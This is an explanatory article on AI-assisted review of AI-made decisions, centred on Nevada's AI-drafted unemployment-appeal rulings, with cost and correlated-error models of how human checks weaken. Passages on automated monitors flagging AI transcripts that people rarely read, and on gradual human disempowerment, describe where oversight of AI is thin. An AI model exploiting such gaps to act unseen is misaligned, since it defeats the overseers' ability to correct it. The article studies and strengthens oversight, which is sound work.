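# AI-assisted review: cheaper oversight and the independence of human judgment

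## What AI-assisted review is and why independence matters

In AI-assisted review, an AI system helps a person check decisions that an AI system has made or drafted. Organizations use it because a human check is slow and expensive compared with the decision it covers. But a reviewer who relies on AI to find an AI's mistakes may miss the same mistakes the AI does.

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) hears appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the old procedure, a referee employed by the state took evidence from all sides and then wrote a ruling. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published in The Nevada Independent in early 2026, reported that a $2.6 million Google tool was about to take over the writing. The tool reads the record of the hearing, checks it against Nevada law and writes a ruling for the referee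 to sign. Officials said the tool takes five minutes and the human check adds another 10 to 30. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours; an earlier report in The Nevada Independent put the average at three hours.

Clerks who interview applicants for US government benefits earned a median of $54,210 a year in May 2025, according to federal figures on Wagedex, a pay-data site. That is about $26 an hour, so a check of 10 to 30 minutes costs roughly $4 to $13 in wages, and a three-hour ruling about $78. Referees do a different job, so these figures only give a sense of scale. On an average appeal, checking a ruling costs much less than writing one. On the simplest appeals, checking saves nothing unless the check is shortened, because a referee could write the ruling in 10 minutes and needs at least that long to check one. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans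 to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* expected checks to be shortened in this way, and said the savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory".

In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and overlooked documents, errors that a referee would need to catch. DETR's director says the agency has fixed these problems. The contract with Google required at least 90% accuracy, measured by the share of rulings that state workers judged correct. This measure is reliable only if the workers judge independently, because a referee who agrees out of habit raises the tool's score without improving its rulings.

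### The delegation model

The Nevada arrangement fits what economists call a delegation model. A principal hands decisions to an AI, pays a cost for each decision that a human reviews, and bears a loss for each error that nobody catches. A textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), writes the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that go out without review, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread when unreviewed actions build on one another. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c_r and nothing when it does not. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest, with a = (c_r − h)/(2βh). With β = 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the principal should leave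 78% of actions unreviewed. That share drops to 8% when harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero once harm exceeds it. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because by the textbook's own account nobody has estimated the parameters in a real deployment.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) does similar accounting for AI agents, with a low cost for each autonomous decision, a higher one for each decision that goes to a human, and a penalty for each autonomous error. Both set-ups penalize errors only in decisions that no human reviewed, so they treat every reviewed decision as harmless. If the reviewer instead misses a share m of the errors, then, leaving aside the spread of errors, the harm that the principal avoids by paying c_r shrinks from h to (1 − m)h, so the value of review depends on m.

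### Why cheap decisions put pressure on human checks

Of the two costs in the model, the AI decision is getting cheaper and the human check is getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance on benchmarks falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. The clerks' median pay rose 16% between 2019 and 2025. Suppose an AI decision costs $1 today and the human check costs $8. If the AI price falls fivefold each year, the decision will cost four cents after two years, and the check will make up more than 99% of the total.

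The cost of review is also part of a larger argument about human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. These institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human labor and judgment, and they depend on them less as AI replaces both. Competition drives this replacement, because a company that keeps strict human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that cedes control to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to public institutions. Once officials see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, they remove it, people lose the skill through lack of practice, and further delegation then seems even more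 reasonable.

That forecast is based on incentives, but AI companies now provide something close to a test case. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so each stage a company automates gives it more reason to remove the human stages that still hold up the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the AI developer Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Automated monitors at the company flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. This can happen even when a human could follow the AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that volume threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the content does.

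European data protection law can block the last step, because it restricts decisions that machines take alone. In the textbook's version of the model, such a rule fixes a at zero for the decisions it covers, whatever the cost. Companies may also want to keep people in charge because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes, workers put less effort into learning about cases that an AI usually decides. But it is easier for a rule to require a reviewer than to make the reviewer spend 30 minutes, so where the check is compulsory, the pressure to cut costs falls on how thorough it is. A draft assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), already reports evidence that organizations apply the requirement of "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

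AI-assisted review is one reply to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI also makes checking cheaper, there is less competitive pressure to drop it. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the checking the AI takes over.

### Six levels of assistance

The AI under review is the system whose decision a person checks, and the assisting AI is the system that helps the person check it. They can be the same system. In Nevada, for example, the tool that writes the ruling also summarizes the record that a referee would use to check it. The assistance level is how much of the review the assisting AI does. The levels are roughly as follows.

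1. Sorting the queue. The assisting AI chooses which cases a person sees first, or sees at all.
2. Pointing to evidence. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from work with children or vulnerable adults, now gives its caseworkers an AI-written summary on top of each referral. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, counts 1,200 cases a month and no published figure for the summaries' accuracy.
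3. Flagging suspected errors. A second model might mark the paragraph of a draft ruling that cites a repealed statute, and leave the referee to look it up.
4. Recommending a verdict. Gizmodo described the Nevada tool this way when the state first announced it: it would recommend that the referee approve, deny or modify a claim.
5. Drafting a decision for approval. By 2026 the Nevada tool had arrived here, with a complete ruling that lacks only a signature.
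6. Sign-off on work that an AI has already reviewed. The 50 transcripts that people read each week at Anthropic come to them after automated filtering, with an AI summary.

From the fifth level on, the default changes. A referee who receives a recommendation still has to act on it for anything to be decided, but one who receives a finished draft can issue the AI's decision with a click. The levels are not ranked by danger, though. No human looks at a case that the assisting AI sorts out of the queue, even though sorting seems like the mildest form of help. Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, and a person will almost never see an error in the others.

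### Three senses of independence

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 appeals and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. A reviewer who misses 20% of those errors lets 100 through, or 1% of all decisions. If the reviewer instead misses 80%, because the AI's mistakes tend to look right to a person too, 400 get through, or 4%. The reviewer's wages are the same in both cases. Cheaper review does not fix this by itself. If a tool cut the price of each check to a quarter but raised the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 80%, the cost per caught error would stay the same and 300 more wrong rulings would go out.

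Statistical independence accounts for the difference between 20% and 80%. A review is an independent check if the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error when the AI has missed it. Two judges' errors are correlated when they err on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. If one errs on 5% of cases and the other on 20%, chance alone would have them err together on 1%, and anything above that is correlation. This can happen without either influencing the other, as when a forged pay stub fools a referee and an AI separately. The risk is greater with two AI systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) observes that many copies of a model run on the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can all fail in the same way.

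Procedural independence means that the reviewer forms a judgment before seeing the AI's. Without it, reviewers are prone to two biases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before reaching their own. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This can also happen when the AI flags nothing and the reviewer assumes that nothing is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the system was wrong and the information to catch it was in front of them. Repetition makes the problem worse, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who approve by reflex after enough requests.

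Organizational independence means that the reviewer has the power to overrule the AI and no incentive to agree with it. According to a legal note on Chambers, a directory of law firms, a human reviewer at a UK employer must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. It is harder to write a rule that removes the incentive to agree. Scholars cited by Fordham IPLJ (2024), a law journal, feared that Nevada's staff would feel pressure to approve the AI's decisions hastily. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent compares Nevada's program to UnitedHealth and Cigna, insurers that have been sued over algorithmic denials of medical claims, and reports that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists time, evidence and authority as things a reviewer can lack while the organization still reports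 that a human is in the loop.

A review can be independent in one of these senses but not in another. A referee who writes down a verdict before opening the AI's draft may still fall for the forged pay stub. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) stresses that referees keep complete decision-making authority, but a referee who reads the AI's ruling first may never want to use that authority to overrule it.

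Overall results can hide the loss. Suppose a separate assisting AI flags 350 of the 500 errors, and the reviewer confirms all 350 and finds 15 of the remaining 150. The catch rate, the share of all errors that the review stops, is a respectable 73%. The unflagged catch rate, the share of the assisting AI's misses that the reviewer finds, is 10%. If the flags alone would have stopped the 350, the reviewer stops only 15 more errors in 10,000 decisions.

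### Scarce attention, or a check in name only

People who favor AI assistance argue that the realistic alternative is often no review. Reading all 100,000 of Anthropic's flagged transcripts each week, at ten minutes apiece, would take more than 400 full-time staff. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that reviewers should spend their time where it improves quality most, since time spent on reliable software is time they can't spend on fragile software. Assistance may even make people more careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research on overreliance in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort. Assistance can also reduce delay. DETR points to claimants who wait for money they need, and to referees who could use the hours they save to judge whether a witness is credible.

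Critics answer that managers cannot treat attention as a fixed amount to be reassigned. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer" because people keep the skills of judgment by using them, and reviewers of AI drafts use them less. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls this a central dilemma of human oversight. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, made the same prediction about the referees: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

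*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. When participants used the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. These results partly support both advocates of AI-assisted review, who promise equal accuracy in less time, and critics, who fear that reviewers will grow more confident without becoming more accurate, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

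The dispute therefore depends on the errors that the AI misses, and organizations seldom publish anything about those. DETR's own list of results, from 2025, includes a reduction of up to 75% in turnaround time and better timeliness and consistency. The list predates the tool's regular use and has no count of the AI's errors that referees caught.

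## Models of shared evidence: what a second opinion is worth

A reviewer who consults an assisting AI gets a second opinion on the case. A few simple models show how much that opinion is worth when it rests on some of the same evidence as the reviewer's own.

### The 1985 formula

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth. If there are n equally good opinions, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the answer is

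n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To see why, suppose each opinion is an estimate of some quantity with variance (average squared error) σ², and the decision-maker averages n of them. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average has variance σ²/n. If the errors have correlation r, each one tends to move with the n − 1 others, and that shared part does not cancel, so the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this factor to work out how many human raters a study needs. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, so it is as accurate as the average of n correlated ones when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

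As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes 21 opinions to match three independent ones, and no number of opinions will match four. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". The bounds also apply to AI judges. The nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

For one reviewer and one AI, the formula is 2/(1 + r). The pair is worth two opinions if r is zero, 1.33 if r is one half, and 1.05 if r is nine tenths.

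Human second opinions have the same problem. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgments in medicine. If their errors were that strongly correlated, a second doctor would add only 0.12 to 0.14 of an independent opinion. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the correlation comes from both doctors being right. Even so, an organization that replaces a second human reader with an AI is giving up a check that was only partly independent.

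Broomell and Budescu also modeled where such correlations come from and found that the most important factor was how strongly the pieces of evidence correlate with each other. In an unemployment appeal, a pay stub and the employer's payroll record usually point the same way, so a referee who relies on one will tend to agree with an AI that relies on the other. They also describe Hogarth's 1978 result that a group can gain more from an adviser who disagrees with the others more often than from the most accurate adviser available. An agency that picks its assisting AI on accuracy alone could therefore overlook one that would help more.

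### Cues, capability and overlap

The 1985 formula assumes equally good sources and a decision-maker who combines them correctly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, a worker forms a tentative answer to a yes-or-no question, sees an AI's recommendation, and decides whether to revise. Yes and no are equally likely at the start.

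The evidence consists of cues. In an appeal these might be the date on a termination letter, the wording of a statute, or the way a witness answered a question. Each cue points toward the right answer on average, but with random noise. The worker and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share some.

A judge's capability is the number of cues the judge has multiplied by how informative each cue is. H is the human's capability and A is the AI's. The human alone is right with probability Φ(√(H/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 2 gives Φ(1), or 84.1%.

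Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the AI's recommendation rests on ten equally informative cues and the referee already has nine of them, λ is 0.9.

A larger AI does not necessarily have a lower overlap. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI draws its cues at random from everything relevant to a type of question, the expected overlap equals the share of those cues that the human has, however many the AI draws. This is awkward for review, because the most expert reviewers will have the highest overlap with their assistant. An AI built differently, or trained on different material, could still have a lower overlap.

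Each judge's cues add up to log-odds, a number that is positive if the evidence favors yes and further from zero if the evidence is stronger. The worker combines her own log-odds with the AI's, and two traits determine how she does it. The first is her awareness of the overlap, k, which runs from 0 to 1: she acts as if the overlap were kλ. At k = 0 she shows correlation neglect, which means that she treats the two opinions as independent although they share evidence. The other trait is her trust in the AI, t. At t = 1 she takes the AI's log-odds at face value, and at t = 0.5 she gives them half the weight that her beliefs would justify. The weights on her own evidence and on the AI's are

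w_H = (H − Akλ) / (H − Ak²λ²)

w_A = t · H(1 − kλ) / (H − Ak²λ²)

She answers yes if the weighted sum is positive. Her accuracy is

Φ( (w_H·H + w_A·A) / √(2(w_H²·H + w_A²·A + 2·w_H·w_A·A·λ)) )

The numerator is the strength of the combined evidence, and the denominator is its noise. The last term under the root is the extra noise from overlap. Noise in a shared cue reaches the worker both through her own reading and through the AI's, so it does not cancel.

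### An equally able assistant

Suppose a referee and her AI are each right 84.1% of the time, so H and A are both 2. If she trusts the AI fully, the two weights are equal and the fraction reduces to √(2/(1 + λ)).

With no overlap this is 1.41, and the pair is right 92.1% of the time. At an overlap of one half it is 1.15 and the pair is right 87.6% of the time, and at nine tenths it is 1.03 and the pair is right 84.8% of the time. So an AI with the same accuracy on its own removes half, about a fifth, or 4% of the referee's errors, depending on how much of its evidence she already had.

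The expression under the square root is the 1985 formula for two opinions, with λ in place of r. The two match exactly because the correlation between the errors of two equally able judges equals the overlap in this model.

Correlation neglect does not reduce the referee's accuracy in this example. She gives each opinion a weight of 1 instead of the 1/(1 + λ) she would use if she were fully aware of the overlap. Scaling both weights by the same factor cannot change her verdict, but it does change her confidence. At an overlap of nine tenths, her log-odds are 1.9 times too large, so she will be 93% confident when the evidence justifies 80%. This matters for a reviewer because she uses her confidence to decide whether a case needs another look.

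### When assistance makes the worker less accurate

A worker who weighs both opinions rationally can never do worse with the AI than without it, or worse than the AI alone. In Kong and colleagues' model, then, any harm from assistance must come from how people use it. They work out the consequences for a worker who neglects the overlap completely, and find three regions:

- In the complementarity region, the worker with the AI is more accurate than either alone.
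- In the impairment region, the worker would do best without the AI.
- In the automation region, the AI alone does best, so the human contribution is negative.

Two thresholds in the AI's capability separate the regions. The worker does better with assistance than without it once the AI's capability exceeds H(t + 2λ − 2)/t. This threshold is above zero only if the overlap exceeds 1 − t/2, so at full trust, assistance can impair the worker only if the overlap exceeds one half. The AI alone outperforms the pair once its capability exceeds H(2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ))/(4tλ). For a worker who is right 84.1% of the time and trusts the AI fully, the thresholds correspond to the following accuracies for the AI alone.

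| Overlap | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | up to 95.1% | above 95.1% |
| 0.5 | never | up to 89.8% | above 89.8% |
| 0.75 | below 76.0% | 76.0% to 86.5% | above 86.5% |
| 0.9 | below 81.4% | 81.4% to 85.0% | above 85.0% |

At an overlap of nine tenths, the pair is the best option only if the AI's accuracy is within a range less than four points wide. An agency would need to measure both the AI and its reviewers very precisely to know that the AI's accuracy was in that range.

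The most surprising result is that a better AI can make the worker less accurate. At an overlap of nine tenths, an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers the same worker's accuracy from 84.1% to 83.6%, and one that is right 70% of the time lowers it to 83.1%. This happens because she counts the evidence she shares with the AI twice and the rest only once. A very weak AI has few cues, so it distorts her judgment little. A better one repeats more of what she already knows, which gives those cues too much weight relative to the cues that only she has, and it adds too little new evidence to make up for this. If the AI improves further, the new evidence eventually outweighs the distortion.

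Some distrust can protect the worker. With the 70% AI, she is right 83.9% of the time if she gives its opinion half weight, compared with 83.1% if she gives it full weight. She still doesn't notice the overlap, but she double-counts less. In general, halving trust from 1 to 0.5 raises the overlap at which impairment begins from one half to three quarters. But she also gains less from a good AI. At an overlap of one half, the AI alone overtakes the half-trusting worker once it is right 88.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a fully trusting worker. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and on the overlap, and a training course that teaches every reviewer to trust the AI more will make some of them less accurate.

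These losses are small, about one percentage point, and an employer could avoid them by withholding the AI's opinion. Based on the model, Kong and colleagues advise doing so in the impairment region, showing the opinion in the complementarity region, and automating beyond that. They also suggest training AI to predict what people miss, since less overlap improves the pair even if the AI alone becomes no more accurate.

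### Do people neglect the overlap?

Some evidence from radiology suggests that they do. In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, the management scholar Alex Moehring described an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on X-rays. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but its help did not make them more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. In Moehring's explanation, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its reading and their own as independent although both came from the same image. In the terms of Kong and colleagues' model, they had both low trust and low awareness.

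Kong and colleagues estimated both traits from ChatBench, a study in which 643 paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker used one of two AI models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates use only the cases in which a worker answered alone, stated their confidence, saw a definite recommendation from the AI and then gave a final answer. That left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

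Assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o was in the automation region because it was right 88.4% of the time alone, while workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8b was on the boundary between complementarity and automation. It was right 78.7% of the time alone and 79.5% with a worker, a difference that could be due to chance. Kong and colleagues assigned these regions by comparing the observed accuracies, so ChatBench illustrates the regions but does not test the formulas for the thresholds.

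The workers did more checking than the totals show. GPT-4o's recommendation was wrong in about 135 of 1,160 cases, and the workers still ended with the right answer in 51 of them, or 38%. That resembles an unflagged catch rate, though the workers were answering quiz questions rather than reviewing decisions. They also ended with a wrong answer in 89 cases where GPT-4o was right. The value of such a reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Leaving wages aside, these workers would improve on GPT-4o alone only if the benefit of catching one of its errors was at least 1.75 times the harm of rejecting one of its correct answers. That is true in some settings, such as benefit decisions, where a wrongful denial may do far more harm than an unnecessary second hearing.

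### How much the estimates can bear

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the rational weight (t = 0.285), even though workers who disagreed with GPT-4o switched to its answer 70% of the time. Part of the reason for the low estimate may be that the researchers measured the AI's evidence by its accuracy on each question over as many as 50 attempts, while workers saw only one attempt. A worker who doesn't know that GPT-4o gets a question right every time has good reason to give its answer less weight than someone who does.

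A simulation by Kong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the workers' choices with a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama-3.1-8b, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

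Better-calibrated trust in a strong AI mostly means overruling it less, which leaves less of an independent check. The rule improves results with GPT-4o, but it follows the AI in 92% of disagreements and is still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

ChatBench provides little evidence about correlation neglect. Awareness of the overlap was only weakly identified. One estimation method put it at 0.315 and another at 1, which would mean no neglect. Kong and colleagues do reject complete neglect, because assuming it makes the model fit far worse. The two methods also give different estimates of the overlap. Kong and colleagues' preferred method gives 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, while the other gives 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order of the two models. At the preferred values, so little evidence is shared that neglecting the overlap would hardly matter. Impairment at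 the estimated level of trust would require an overlap above 0.86, far higher than any of these estimates.

With the preferred method, the estimated overlap is about 0.20 in math, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. It may well be higher for reviewers of official decisions. A Nevada referee and the tool that drafts her ruling work from the same hearing record and statutes, and the only other thing she has is mainly her memory of the hearing. Nobody has estimated the overlap in that setting.

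How the AI presents its evidence may matter as much as the overlap. The worker in the model receives only the AI's total, so she cannot tell which of its cues she already had. If the AI listed its cues and she counted each one once, she would be right 89.0% of the time instead of 87.6% in the example of the equally able assistant with an overlap of one half. An assisting AI that points to evidence can therefore be more useful than one that recommends a verdict, even if both have read the same file. However, she has to go through the list to get this benefit, which takes longer than reading a verdict.

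### An earlier version with different stakes

In February 2026, the same team published a more general framework, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gain from assistance equals the value the AI's new information would have if the human used it perfectly, minus a penalty for how she actually uses it. Assistance therefore does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds that value. The result holds for any bias, not only correlation neglect, and for several common measures of error.

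They then apply it to a person who estimates a quantity, such as the amount a claimant is owed, and whose loss is the square of her error. She trusts the AI fully and neglects the overlap. Much of the result carries over to the later model. Impairment again requires an overlap of more than one half, and a sufficiently capable AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable" in this sense, provided people do not learn to use AI better. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would add something unless the AI already had all of her evidence.

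The models give different results when overlap is high. In the yes-or-no model, the band in which complementarity is possible narrows as overlap grows, but it disappears only when the overlap is complete. In the February model, complementarity disappears earlier, at an overlap of three quarters if the person's own evidence is exactly as precise as what she knew beforehand. Under those assumptions, an equally able AI with an overlap of nine tenths raises her expected squared error by about 7%, whereas in the yes-or-no model it raises accuracy slightly, from 84.1% to 84.8%.

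The difference comes from how confidence affects each kind of answer. A yes-or-no answer is right or wrong regardless of how sure the worker felt. When she estimates a quantity, counting the same evidence twice moves her estimate too far, and the error grows with the size of the overshoot.

A medical example from Amin and colleagues shows why this matters for decisions too. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. If only one of them has judged the case and flags it, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%, perhaps enough to start treatment. But if both read the same scan in the same way and always agree, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would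 believe it was 83.1% and might treat a patient who is probably healthy.

### A reviewer with fixed evidence

In both models, the human's evidence is fixed before the AI's opinion arrives. The AI can change how she weighs her cues, but it cannot reduce the number she has. Amin and colleagues mention that the overlap could shift if people redirected their attention, but they do not model this. So neither model can represent a reviewer who stops looking for evidence because she has the AI's opinion, and both may make assistance seem safer than it is. ChatBench has the same limit, since the workers in these estimates had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. A referee who opens a finished draft has not committed to an answer first, and she may never collect the cues that the models assume she has.

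## Models of the reviewer's effort

The amount of evidence a reviewer collects depends on how much effort the search takes and how likely she is to find an error. As an AI becomes more accurate, an hour of checking turns up fewer errors, so she has less reason to check. Even a reviewer without automation bias, who knows the AI's exact error rate and dislikes mistakes, will check less as the AI improves.

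### Manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. If she notices an error, she redoes the task herself. The chance that she notices an error, when there is one, is the detection function

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

Here s is the worker's checking effort and α is her checking ability, both from 0 to 1. At full effort, a worker with an ability of 0.5 notices half of the AI's errors, and one with an ability of 1 notices two thirds. A worker notices the most errors per unit of effort at the start, because obvious errors turn up early.

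A delegated task succeeds with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

where p_a is the chance that the AI gets it right and p_w is the chance that the worker does. The second term covers the cases in which the AI errs, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds.

In the default example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. A full unit of checking costs the worker 1, and the institution bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the model's behavior visible and did not estimate them from data.

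Suppose that doing the task herself costs the worker 2.5, whether at the start or as a redo. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Workflow | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checked delegation, ability 0.5 | 75.6% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

The worker prefers either kind of delegation to manual work because the AI spares her most of the effort, but the institution is better off only if she checks well.

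The worker checks only if the first bit of effort is worthwhile. If she notices an error, she can redo the task, which lowers her payoff by 2.5 but has a three-in-four chance of turning a failure into a success, a gain of 14. Noticing an error is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI errs 35% of the time, and effort at first finds errors at a rate of 2α per unit, where α is her ability. Checking is worthwhile if 0.35 × 8 × 2α is more than 1, so her ability must exceed 0.18. If the AI is right 95% of the time, her ability would have to exceed 1.25, which is above the top of the scale, so even the most able worker checks nothing.

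The institution would still like her to check. An error she notices is worth 18.75 to the institution, and its share of the cost of effort is only 0.3 per unit. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the institution would want anyone with an ability above 0.16 to do some checking. The worker's indifference in this example is therefore a problem of incentives, because careful review would still be worth its cost to the institution.

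Results can improve even when a worker checks less, because the AI's improvement can outweigh the loss of checking. A worker with an ability of 0.5 notices 40% of the AI's errors when the AI is right 65% of the time, 21% when it is right 80% of the time, and none once it is right 87.5% of the time. Over the same range, the success rate rises from 75.6% to 83.1% and then to 87.5%.

### Why a slightly better AI can make results worse

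A worker who delegates tasks and checks the AI's output reduces her effort gradually, but she moves between delegation and manual work abruptly. Her payoff is linear in the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best to delegate all of them or none, and a small change in the AI can make her switch.

In one example, a fast worker can do the task with an effort of 1.25 and has a checking ability of only 0.1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the work herself and succeeds 75% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 66%, the saved effort outweighs the extra failures for her, and she delegates without checking. Success drops from 75% to 66%, although an institution that tracked only the AI's accuracy would record a small improvement. Success stays below its old level until the AI's accuracy reaches 75%.

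Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters from records, using one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, but also that a rational person with the same parameters would have ignored the AI and worked alone. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, and a difference of two cases is too small to support a stronger claim.

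### Tools that make checking cheaper

Huang and colleagues model a reward for visible checking, which is the closest their paper comes to an AI tool that makes checking less burdensome. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort affects the worker as if checking were one fifth less burdensome, and it leads more workers to check.

Their formulas also work for larger cuts. If a tool halves the cost of checking, it halves the minimum ability at which checking is worthwhile, from 0.18 to 0.09 with the weaker AI and from 1.25 to 0.625 with the stronger one. Some workers would then check even an AI that is right 95% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a worker with an ability of 0.5 would notice 44% of its errors instead of 21%. Her total cost of checking would also rise, from 0.26 to 0.39, because the benefit of each unit of effort now exceeds its cost. The best case for AI-assisted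 review is that lowering the cost of checking leads workers to check more.

But easier checking also makes delegation more attractive. Suppose the fast worker now has an ability of 0.2 and an AI that is right 65% of the time. She does the work herself. If a tool halves the effort of checking, she switches to checked delegation, and her success rate falls from 75% to 72.5%. The institution's payoff also falls, from 7.13 to 6.66. An employer should expect this only where workers can still do the work by hand, which is no longer an option once an AI drafts every decision, as in the Nevada appeals.

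### How many errors get through

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error she finds takes R minutes to repair. One she misses takes up c minutes later on, usually someone else's. She decides in advance how long to check, and she counts the time lost to missed errors as if it were her own, so unlike the worker in Huang and colleagues' model, she has the same interests as her employer.

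If she is calibrated, meaning that she knows the AI's true error rate q, her best checking time is

V = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Below the error rate q†, checking takes the reviewer more time than it saves on average, so she stops. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if it goes uncaught, so q† is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results.

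| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column barely changes. She stops checking when another minute isn't worth spending. That depends only on how likely it is that an error remains, so she stops at the same probability whether the AI is good or bad. Until the AI is good enough that she doesn't check it at all, improving it saves her time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. A falling catch rate can therefore be a sign of sensible behavior. At an error rate of 1% she misses most of the errors, but no more drafts go out with errors than at 20%.

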